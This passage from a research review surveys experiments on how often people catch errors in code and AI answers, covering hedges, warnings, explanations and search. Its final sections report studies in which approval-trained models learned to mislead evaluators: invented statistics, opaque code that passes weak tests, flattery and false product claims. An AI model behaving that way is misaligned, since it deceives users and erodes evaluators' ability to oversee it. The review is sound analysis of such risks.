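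The 2022 paper reports that reviewers who focused on security were eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Counting both flaws together, the group without instructions found 12% of them and the groups with instructions found 54%, so the detection rate rose about four and a half times. Such a big effect from a sentence or two of guidance suggests that many reviewers had the necessary knowledge but were looking for something else. One who missed the password leak said he had been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". Security was also a rare topic in reviews of a real project. In one study that Braz and colleagues cite, only about 1% of review comments on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, concerned possible security flaws.

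Two more groups in 2022 had a security checklist as well as the instruction to focus on security, but neither found significantly more flaws than the people given only the instruction. One checklist had 22 items and the other had only seven, all relevant to the code. Both included items that pointed towards the planted flaws. Some reviewers ignored the checklist or read it after finishing, and a checklist could not make up for missing knowledge. One developer, for example, considered the hash function and decided that MD5 was a good choice.

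Every version of the code contained a flaw, so neither experiment measured how often reviewers would have reported problems in safe code. An instruction to look for security problems may make people report more of everything. That can't explain much of the improvement in the 2022 study, because reviewers got credit only if they identified the particular flaw. The instruction could still cause more false alarms, which developers would notice if every review began with it.

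An alternative is to use more reviewers. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues, 2013) tested security reviews of web applications that contained SQL injections. Braz and colleagues summarise the result as relatively low effectiveness, and their 2022 paper cites the study for the point that finding one vulnerability may take several reviewers, which is expensive. The number needed depends heavily on the instructions reviewers get. At the rates in the table, if reviewers missed flaws independently of each other, a team without instructions would need more than 20 people to have an even chance of catching the password leak. Two people told to look for security problems would have a 71% chance. Both calculations are optimistic because real reviewers share gaps in their knowledge.

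### Experience and time

In both experiments by Braz's team, people with more years of professional programming or Java experience were not significantly more likely to find the flaws, after the researchers adjusted for other factors. In the 2021 experiment, people who reviewed code more often did better, as did those who said they actively considered vulnerabilities while writing code. In the 2022 experiment, reviewing more often was not linked to better detection, and considering vulnerabilities was linked only to finding the password leak.

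These results don't rule out a benefit from expertise, because each analysis had around 20 variables and about 150 people and could easily miss a moderate effect. The developers often blamed a lack of knowledge, especially for MD5, which is hard to object to without knowing it is unsafe. The one person who found the password leak without instructions worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs. Such specific knowledge may matter more than years of experience, which fits McAleese and colleagues' observation that contractors with plenty of Python experience did not always know the library used in the code they were reviewing.

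Six of Kabir's twelve participants also blamed a lack of expertise for the errors they missed. But the researchers found no significant relation between how familiar people said they were with a topic and whether they overlooked a wrong answer. This is weak evidence because there were so few participants, and people may misjudge their own familiarity.

The evidence on time is weaker because none of these experiments assigned some reviewers more time than others. In the 2022 security study, reviewers who spent longer were more likely to find the password leak, but they chose their own pace and may simply have been more careful. Reviewers with longer interruptions were less likely to find the leak. Neither factor had a significant effect on finding MD5. In the 2021 study, the length of the review made no significant difference.

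Extra time should help most when reviewers can use it to run a test or trace a value through the code. It won't help them notice that a familiar-looking function is unsafe unless they already suspect it enough to look it up. Comparing the studies doesn't show whether extra time helps. OpenAI's contractors spent about 25 times as long on each program as Kabir's participants spent on each answer, but the bugs they were looking for had been made difficult on purpose.

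### Is AI-written code harder to check?

Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that AI removes a safeguard. Programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand have to understand it first. But nothing forces a reviewer to understand an AI-generated change that has already passed the automatic tests, and people tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work. Reviewers can also overestimate how well they understand a colleague's change, but the colleague probably had to understand the code to write it.

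Researchers could test whether AI-written code is harder to check by giving reviewers human-written and AI-written programs for the same tasks, with errors of similar severity, and comparing detection rates. None of the experiments described so far does this. Kabir and colleagues presented human and AI answers side by side, but the human answers were accepted ones that served as part of the ground truth, so there was no matching set of human errors to find.

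Several researchers have instead kept the code the same and changed its label. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises the largest such experiment, by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labelled as written by a person or by an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but more complex code led them to accept more of the incorrect revisions.

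Smaller studies suggest that an AI label makes reviewers a little more careful. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Tang and colleagues in which 28 students validated and repaired AI-generated code. Those who knew where the code came from put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better on some measures. In another experiment, by Huang and colleagues, 37 students accepted slightly fewer changes when they were labeled as machine-written, though the machine was a repair tool older than today's language models.

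In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software professionals while they reviewed four short Python files, with up to ten minutes for each. People had written all the code before ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot came out, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage had the label for only some participants.

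Reviewers looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code. Their eyes' jumps between points, which get shorter when people read closely, did not change in length. Khojah and colleagues conclude that the label drew more attention without making the review more thorough. The label's design may explain some of the extra time. It highlighted the passage and included the prompt that had supposedly produced it, which 14 participants used in their review. The researchers had planted faults in the files but did not count how many the participants found, so the experiment doesn't show whether looking longer helped.

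In surveys, reviewers describe a much bigger change in behaviour. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners who had reviewed both human and AI contributions. About 65% said they initially trusted AI-written changes less. 44% said they would block a change they still had doubts about if an AI had written it, compared with 19% if a human had. By contrast, 20 of Khojah's 32 participants said after the session that they had judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria.

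The label experiments give little sign of automation bias, but they can't test whether AI-written errors are more convincing. MD5 allows a rough comparison. Braz's team found that 39% of developers told to focus on security missed it in human-written code. In Naiakshina and colleagues' experiment, 32% of the warned developers accepted it from an AI assistant. The tasks were too different to show which source is harder to check.

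For other errors, rates measured on human code may not apply to AI-generated code, since AI systems make different mistakes. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared human code with the output of three language models. The AI-written code was generally simpler and more repetitive, but it contained more high-risk security vulnerabilities. If Singh and colleagues' result holds more widely, the simplicity should help reviewers reject faulty code. But reviewers often overlook security flaws unless told to look for them, so the additional vulnerabilities should lower the share of errors they catch.

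## Reading experiments: how style, length and confidence affect belief in false text

A code reviewer can run the program, but someone reading an AI system's answer to a factual question has only the wording, what they already know and perhaps a search engine. Researchers can isolate the effect of fluency more easily in prose than in code, because they can reword an answer without changing its facts. Participants in the experiments below were online workers, mostly without special knowledge of the subject.

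### The same answer with and without a hedge

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) came closest to changing the style alone in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. They collected answers to eight yes-or-no medical questions from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, a search chatbot, which got four right and four wrong. One group of participants saw answers that began "Yes" or "No". In two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge instead, either "I'm not sure, but it seems like" or an impersonal version such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose the hedged answers at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether the answer was correct. The rest of the text was identical.

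The experiment had 404 participants, including a fourth group who answered without AI. They could use any resources and took about two minutes per question. In the table, an error counts as detected if the participant's own answer contradicted the AI's wrong one.

| | No hedges | "I'm not sure, but…" | "It's not clear, but…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 33% | 48% | 40% |
| False alarm rate | 12% | 10% | 11% |
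| Sensitivity (d′), from these rates | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Ignoring the AI and tossing a coin would have detected half of the errors, but with a 50% false alarm rate. The first-person hedge significantly raised overall accuracy, from 64% to 73%. The impersonal hedge had a smaller effect that could be due to chance.

A hedge mostly made people more suspicious of the answer it appeared in, rather than better at telling whether that answer was wrong. In the group with impersonal hedges, people detected 48% of the errors in hedged answers and 33% in unhedged ones, but their false alarm rate also rose, from 5% to 17%. In the first-person group, people detected 52% of errors with a hedge and 44% without, and d′ was about 1.3 either way.

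The first-person group did better overall partly because it was also better at judging unhedged answers. It detected 44% of the errors in them, compared with 33% in the group that never saw hedges, and had fewer false alarms. Perhaps seeing hedges on some answers leads people to read all of them more critically. But these comparisons are exploratory and are based on about two questions per person, and the groups did not differ significantly in how often they said they had searched the web.

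A hedge should be more useful if it appears mainly on answers likely to be wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much readers learn from a model's ordinary wording. Each of 301 participants read answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers scored these estimates by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect discrimination.

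With the models' default explanations, readers distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, these values correspond to a d′ of about 0.3 for the readers and 1.0 for the models. The models' probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about likely errors that their explanations did not convey.

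In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues prompted the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". They kept only the judgments where this wording matched the model's internal probability. In this subset, readers were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than with the default explanations, and their confidence was closer to the models' accuracy. The analysis is a simulation, because no participant saw only matched explanations.

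Showing people an AI's uncertainty can also make them more likely to accept its answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people the same AI answers to eight medical questions. Half the answers were wrong. Some participants saw individual words shaded red according to how low a probability the model had assigned them. They detected 43% of the errors, compared with 48% for people who saw no uncertainty information, and their false alarm rate was 11% instead of 17%. They agreed with the AI significantly more often overall but were no more accurate. Perhaps readers who see only a few red words assume the rest has been checked, but the experiment did not test this.

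Confident wording can greatly increase people's reliance on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested about 25 people per experiment and found that 4% relied on an answer introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% on one with "I'm pretty sure it's", and 84% on one with "I am sure it's". These figures measure reliance rather than error detection.

### Do warnings help, or only spread suspicion?

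Chatbots often display a standing notice that they can make mistakes. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested such a notice on 419 people, who each rated 18 answers to general questions on a scale from "completely inaccurate" to "completely accurate". Six answers were genuine, six contained a minor error and six a major one. For half of the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information. Participants spent about 13 minutes on the 18 answers, or roughly 43 seconds on each, including time to press buttons to like, dislike or share it.

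| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors detected | 25% | 32% |
| Major errors detected | 48% | 57% |
| Average rating of genuine answers (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 4.00 |

The warning helped people tell true answers from false ones, because it lowered belief in false answers but not in true ones. The improvement was modest, and people still missed about two thirds of the minor errors. The result may depend on the material, since Nahar and colleagues cite a study by van der Meer and colleagues in which warnings reduced trust in authentic news stories.

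Participants rated 72% of the genuine answers as accurate, and the other 28% includes any they were unsure about, so the false alarm rate was at most 28%. The researchers describe detection as "near or below chance levels", but they set chance at 40% because two of the five points on the scale counted as detecting an error. People who lean towards believing an answer will score below that even if they can tell true from false. Without a warning, the average ratings were 3.98 for genuine answers, 3.29 for minor errors and 2.56 for major ones, so participants could tell them apart to some extent.

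The minor and major errors differed in style as well as size. For one question, the true answer was "white". The minor version changed this to "pale violet hue", while the major version changed it to "a brilliant shade of neon green" and called it a closely guarded secret of space agencies. Readers may have rejected the major version because it sounded like a tabloid. ChatGPT also wrote both kinds of error on request, and its unprompted mistakes seldom contain such obvious clues.

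Two thirds of the answers were false, far more than a user of a current chatbot would expect. A warning may work better during a 13-minute session in which it is often justified than after people have seen it every day for a year above mostly correct answers.

### Assertive answers and the errors raters report

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested both assertive and cautious answers by adding hidden instructions to the prompts of five language models. One instruction was to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". The researchers asked crowdworkers to mark the answers for several kinds of error, including factual ones, and to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. They also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

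| Style requested | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, but crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. If every report was correct, crowdworkers caught about 9% of the wrong assertive answers, 21% of the wrong ordinary ones and 57% of the wrong cautious ones. These upper limits are rough because the crowdworkers judged a larger set of answers than the researchers did.

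The models wrote new text for each instruction, so this design does not isolate style as well as the experiment by Kim, Liao and their team. The cautious answers were generally shorter and made fewer factual claims, so there was less to check. The models also refused to answer far more often under the cautious instruction, and these figures exclude refusals. The 300 checked answers were spread over five styles, so the 12.5% represents only about six wrong answers. The effect of assertiveness is probably real, since hedging changed detection even when the facts stayed the same, but it may well be smaller than it appears in the table.

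The other two styles used simple or complex language. Crowdworkers reported similar levels of error in both (5.1% and 4.4%), although the researchers found more errors in the simple answers. A confident tone seems to have affected readers more than complex language did.

A further test suggests that raters judge facts partly by their overall impression of an answer. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer to a different question from the one on the screen. These answers were obviously irrelevant, which should not affect whether their statements were true, but raters reported more factual errors in them. Raters could likewise miss a false claim in an answer that makes a good impression. They also gave more assertive answers higher marks for quality (a correlation of 0.68), which matters for models trained to win approval.

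### Longer explanations

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. The shortest versions had a median of nine words and stated only the answer and how sure the model was. Short explanations had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and long ones 64 to 115. People were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with none, and more confident still if the explanation was long. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

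The long versions gave more of the reasoning, not just more words. A physicist could have used it to find a mistake about colliding carts, one of the topics, but most participants lacked the knowledge to do so. On the multiple-choice questions, where participants also gave their own answers, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

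In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) also found that adding an explanation to an AI answer made people rely on it more, whether it was correct or not. The study had 308 participants answer difficult questions. With an explanation, they rated the answer's justification more highly and were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

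### Explanations compared with source passages

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared AI explanations with the evidence behind them. Eighty crowdworkers each judged 20 claims, half of them false, that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some read a ChatGPT explanation that called the claim true or false. Others read the ten automatically chosen Wikipedia paragraphs that ChatGPT had used as evidence. There was no time limit.

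Explanations raised accuracy from 59% to 74%, and passages raised it to 73%. Readers took 1.0 minutes per claim with explanations and 2.5 with passages. Accuracy differed more between the two when the claims were split by whether ChatGPT's verdict was correct.

| What participants saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
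| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against, both by ChatGPT | 73% | 56% |

People who read only the explanation detected 35% of ChatGPT's errors, with a false alarm rate of 13%. These rates are close to those for unhedged medical answers in the table above, although the task was different. The figures are imprecise because each group had only 16 people.

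Adding the passages to the explanation raised detection to 43%, but the increase was not significant, and people who had only the passages detected more, at 54%. People who had both took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they probably read the evidence, but the wrong verdict may still have influenced how they read it.

When ChatGPT gave arguments for both sides instead of a verdict, people did better on the claims it had judged wrongly. They did worse on those it had judged correctly, because they had to choose between two plausible arguments. One claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. ChatGPT's argument for the claim put him third, and its argument against put him fifth. Fifth was correct, but nothing in the wording of the two arguments showed this.

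At the rates in the table, people judge claims more accurately with explanations than with passages if the AI is right more than about 70% of the time. ChatGPT was right on 78% of these claims, and newer models would do better. If a model were right 95% of the time and the rates in the table stayed the same, people reading explanations would average about 84% accuracy, compared with 78% for people reading passages. The people reading explanations would still accept 65% of the wrong ones.

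When people correctly overruled ChatGPT's explanation, the most common reason (41%) was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT called false a claim that Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York, but then said he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that people also relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. However, only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were inconsistent, and those three may have differed in other ways. If a more fluent model contradicted itself less, readers would lose a clue that they can spot without outside knowledge.

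### Searching for evidence

An AI answer can stop people from looking elsewhere. In Kim and colleagues' experiment on hedging, 93% of the people without AI said they had based their answer on their own internet search, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged AI answers. The people without AI got 65% right on the questions where the AI was wrong, about twice as many as those who saw its answers. But they were less accurate on the questions where the AI was right, at 78% compared with 88%.

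Making a search engine easy to reach may help people detect errors. Villavicencio and colleagues put a Google search panel next to the AI's answer. About half of the people who saw no uncertainty information said they had used their own search, and they detected 48% of the errors, compared with 33% in the earlier medical experiment. The experiments used different answers and participants, so the search panel may not explain the difference. People who saw a diagram of the uncertainty of each reasoning step searched on fewer questions (25%, compared with 34%) and clicked fewer links. They seem to have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking.

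In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 560 participants each rate nine answers, of which three were genuine, three had minor errors and three had major errors. They assigned one group to see only the answers, another to see the top three Google results as well, and a third to run a search and upload a screenshot of the results. They report average ratings on a five-point scale rather than detection rates.

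| Average accuracy rating | No search | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor errors | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major errors | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Searching helped people tell true answers from false ones. Both search groups believed false answers less without believing true ones less, and those who searched for themselves believed true ones more. When people did their own searches, the gap in belief between genuine answers and answers with minor errors grew from 0.32 points to 0.74. But people still rated answers with minor errors well above the middle of the scale, even though about 91% of the search results included a correct answer. They either overlooked the relevant line or didn't think it contradicted what they had read. Search results will be less helpful on harder questions.

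Outside an experiment, people also have to suspect something before they search. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), an AI search tool reported a very small cargo space for a large SUV because it used the figure with the rear seats up. Participants seldom asked a follow-up question about this on their own, but they were more likely to when colour highlighting marked the number as uncertain. Unlike the random hedges, the highlighting marked a figure that was wrong.

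Clickable sources also helped in the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, where they made people rely less on wrong answers and more on correct ones. But people don't always check an answer carefully when they have links. One participant in the 2024 hedging experiment assumed that an answer was right if the title of a linked page agreed with it.

### Reading time and motivation

As with the code reviews, none of these experiments assigned readers different amounts of time. Where people chose their own pace, those who took longer were not clearly more accurate. Si and colleagues found almost no correlation between time and accuracy overall (0.10), and a negative one among people who read only ChatGPT's explanations (−0.54). Slower readers may have been less sure or had harder claims to judge. People also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on correct ones, which suggests that the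 errors rarely made them look more closely.

Paying per task can discourage checking. Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers £0.60 to examine a pair of answers for seven kinds of error. Median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair. Looking up every fact would have taken longer and lowered the worker's hourly pay. A patient checking advice about their own medicine has more reason to be careful than these workers, and might detect more errors.

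How people use their time seems to matter more than how much of it they spend. In the hedging experiment, participants without AI took 1.6 minutes per question, and nearly all of them searched for information themselves. Participants who could read the AI's unhedged answers took 2.1 minutes and were less accurate overall.

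## Whether training on human approval makes wrong answers harder to catch

Hosking and colleagues found that raters tend to give assertive answers higher marks, so RLHF could make wrong answers more convincing without anyone intending it. Researchers can test this by showing people answers to the same questions from a model before and after RLHF, then comparing how many of the wrong ones they accept.

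*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, describes a widely cited experiment on training models with human approval. People accepted many more wrong answers after the training. Critics have since found serious faults in how the researchers trained their models, so the cause of the increase is disputed.

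### Correctness, judgment and reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three ways of scoring an output:

- True correctness is whether the output is right according to the ground truth.
- Human judgment is whether a person with limited time considers it right.
- The training reward is an automatic score that stands in for human judgment, because asking a person about every output during training would cost too much.

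Training raises the third score, and human judgment may rise with it even if true correctness does not. The researchers call the result "U-Sophistry" (the U stands for "unintended") when a model gets better at convincing people without getting better at the task.

The reading task used passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Each passage came with a question and two possible answers. The model, based on Llama-2-7B, chose an answer and argued for it. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but reading all of it would have taken about 15 minutes. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one.

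Wen and colleagues trained this model with two rewards. The task-specific reward was modeled on people's verdicts on similar arguments in an earlier study. The general reward was modeled on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers and pick the better one.

In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a difficult problem. They could write tests and run the program. A full test suite, averaging 34 tests per problem, determined whether the program was actually correct.

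The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to build a reward from them, so no person's approval entered this training directly. Instead, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the suite, because evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between evaluators and 0.49 between true correctness and the verdicts.

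The evaluators were probably better than average, because Wen and colleagues started with 45 readers and 20 programmers and dropped those who were careless, cheated or agreed blindly with the model. No evaluator knew whether an output came from the model before or after training, and none saw the same question twice.

### More errors accepted

In the table, the error rate is the share of all judgments that were wrong. The false acceptance rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the before and after rates are both for wrong answers to the same questions. Each row includes about 100 such questions.

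| Task and training reward | Error rate before | Error rate after | False acceptance before | False acceptance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues report in their abstract that the false positive rate, their term for false acceptance, increased "by 24.1%" on reading and "18.3%" on programming. These figures are percentage points, and the relative increase was about 60% on both tasks.

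After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance on the reading task, where guessing would give a 50% error rate. On programming, their detection rate fell from about 70% to 52%. These figures slightly overstate the evaluators' performance, because "unsure" counted as not accepting the output.

After training, the share of outputs that evaluators approved rose by 6.0 points on reading with the task-specific reward, 9.4 points on reading with the general reward, and 14.3 points on programming, but correctness hardly changed. On programming, the evaluators' error rate rose by 14.4 points, so nearly all of the extra approval was mistaken.

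The figures for the general reward suggest that evaluators became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more trusting of every answer. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of how rewards shape language models, gives the change in correctness under this reward as −1.8 points. Combined with the changes in approval and error rate, this implies that wrong answers evaluators accepted rose by about 9 points as a share of all answers, while correct answers they rejected fell by only about 2. By a rough calculation, d′ dropped from about 0.5 to 0.1, which is close to guessing.

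Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after training, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the results either. The increase was statistically significant in all three cases, but only narrowly for the ten programmers (p = 0.049).

Reduced effort doesn't explain the missed errors. Programmers spent an average of 558 seconds on each program from the trained model, compared with 540 before training, and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. Readers used their full three minutes in both cases. This also suggests that the time limit was tight, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have caught the extra errors in an hour.

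As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead and had people judge their outputs on 160 of the questions. These models became more accurate, and false acceptance rose much less than with the other rewards. On the reading task, the smaller rise was partly because evaluators found the arguments unconvincing and chose "unsure", which is a weaker kind of success than spotting the error. On the programming task, evaluators' confidence became a better guide to whether they were right.

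### How wrong outputs passed the check

In one case, the original model and the trained model both wrote incorrect programs for the same problem. The original model's program failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full test suite, but it passed all four of the evaluator's tests, and the evaluator was certain it was correct.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests people write. A simpler explanation is that training rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, and people with ten minutes to check a program also write easy tests. A program that handles simple cases but fails on hard ones would pass both, so evaluators would miss its errors because their tests were too similar to those used in training.

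The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled branches. For another problem, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the test suite and the trained model's passed only 32.6%. But the original model's program was clearly laid out, and evaluators saw without running a test that it had missed a condition. They couldn't follow the trained model's program, so they wrote three tests, and the program passed all of them.

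Obvious warning signs also disappeared. In one problem, a cinema clerk starts with no change and sells 25-rouble tickets to a queue of people holding notes of 25, 50 or 100 roubles. The original program checked the notes of the previous two customers even when there weren't two. Evaluators rejected it because they expected this line to crash. In Python, a negative list position counts back from the end, so the line would instead have checked the wrong customer's note. The program was still wrong, so the rejection counted as correct, although the reason was slightly wrong. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it checked that an earlier customer existed before looking two places back, and it passed five tests.

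Both models invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more relevant. It defended a wrong answer about the funding of open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as evidence that the answer was correct. The original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model kept to one side, so readers lost the kind of clue that had helped participants in Si and colleagues' study overrule ChatGPT.

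These explanations come from selected examples and evaluators' comments. Wen and colleagues measured the programs' complexity but didn't test how much each change contributed to false acceptance.

The researchers also tried to catch the wrong programs automatically with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Such probes had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but the probe did little better than chance on the approval-trained model.

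### The missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a paper for ICLR's blog track, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue that faults in the training may have caused much of the effect. They wanted to build on the experiment and first reran the reading task with the original code. Their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

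The code cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text was enough to settle the question, and for about 86 to 88% of the examples it was not. This estimate relies on GPT-4o's judgment, but the model answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when it had the full story.

Neither reward model had access to any of the story. Each scored an argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself, so it couldn't check quotations or tell whether the answer was right. Since the model in training usually couldn't find the right answer either, learning to sound convincing was its main way to earn more reward.

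The critics then corrected the reading-task experiment that used the general reward. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%.

Chandna and colleagues define the original failure as accuracy falling as the reward rises, and they attribute it entirely to the missing information. But when they kept the newer model and prompts and cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose, so the change of model or prompts also made a difference. Their definition is also narrow, because if a model keeps guessing while its arguments become more persuasive, people will accept more wrong answers even though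 accuracy hasn't fallen.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited the evaluators' information, because people who judge AI outputs often lack time to check a long source. The first author added that judges in the earlier study behind the task-specific reward hadn't seen the whole story either. The point about time has some merit, since evaluators can't read 5,000 tokens in three minutes.

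But the reply covers only part of the problem. The judges in the earlier study had other help, such as a tool that marked whether quotations were genuine. A rater's lack of time also doesn't justify hiding the story from the model answering the question. As the critics point out, the original paper mentions neither restriction, although it describes the training as a standard RLHF pipeline.

This criticism applies less to the programming result, because the reward there ran real tests on each program, so a model could earn it by solving the problem. But the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit may have encouraged dense code, which would help explain why evaluators found it hard to read. They didn't test this by retraining a model on programming, and they didn't rerun the task-specific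 reward or repeat the human study.

The critique therefore seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such outputs, because a developer would normally make sure that a model can see the text it has to answer questions about. It does not undermine the claim that people misjudged these particular outputs, since the evaluators had the passage or the full problem in front of them and still accepted more wrong outputs after the model's RLHF training.

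However, the repaired experiment doesn't show that the remaining errors were easy to catch, because nobody asked people to judge the 28% of answers that were still wrong. If false acceptance had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original study, then out of every 100 answers, people would have accepted about 24 wrong ones before training and 20 afterwards. The model would have become safer to use overall, even though its errors were harder to notice.

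### Approval-trained models that had the facts

A later experiment avoids one of these faults because its model had access to the facts it needed. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a chatbot to advise shoppers. The chatbot could consult a table of each product's features, though some entries were blank. Shoppers couldn't see the features and had to ask. During training, a larger language model played the customer and rated the advice before learning whether the product was suitable.

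The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with either this chatbot or a second one, whose simulated customer had learned more about the outcome before rating the advice. Participants rated their satisfaction out of five, found out whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and then rated their satisfaction again.

| | Rated before the outcome | Rated after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
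| Satisfaction when first asked | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The columns show when the simulated customer gave its rating in training. People liked the two chatbots about equally at first, so their immediate approval didn't show which one gave bad advice. Shoppers had no way to check what the chatbot told them, so these figures are not detection rates. The human study also left out the original, untrained model, so it doesn't show how much of the regret was caused by approval training.

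*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a second paper on the same models, fills part of that gap by comparing what a chatbot claimed before and after training on human approval.

| Whether the product had the requested feature | Chatbot claimed it did, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown to the chatbot | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| No | 11.8% | 67.9% |

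Before training, the chatbot was about seven times as likely to claim a feature when the product had it as when it didn't. After training, it was only about 1.4 times as likely, so even an attentive shopper could learn little from the claim. Liang and colleagues also estimated the chatbot's internal probability that each feature was present. They concluded that training had mostly weakened the link between this probability and the chatbot's claims, rather than making the probability less accurate.

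A model can therefore make convincing errors even when it has the relevant information. But the simulated customer, like Wen's reward models, had no access to the facts when it gave its rating. How far the two studies' results apply to commercial training depends on how often paid raters check what they read, and how often they miss errors when they do.

### Evidence from deployed models

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) mentions the case alongside earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who analysed human preferences that Anthropic had collected for training. Raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training language models to score well on models of such preferences sometimes made their answers less truthful.

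Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in products. But they attribute those cases to feedback from users, and think feedback from paid annotators differs in an important way. An annotator usually has instructions and is paid to check the answer, while a user may click a thumbs-up because the answer was pleasant. This difference is plausible, but annotators in the experiments described earlier also rewarded confidence and missed errors.

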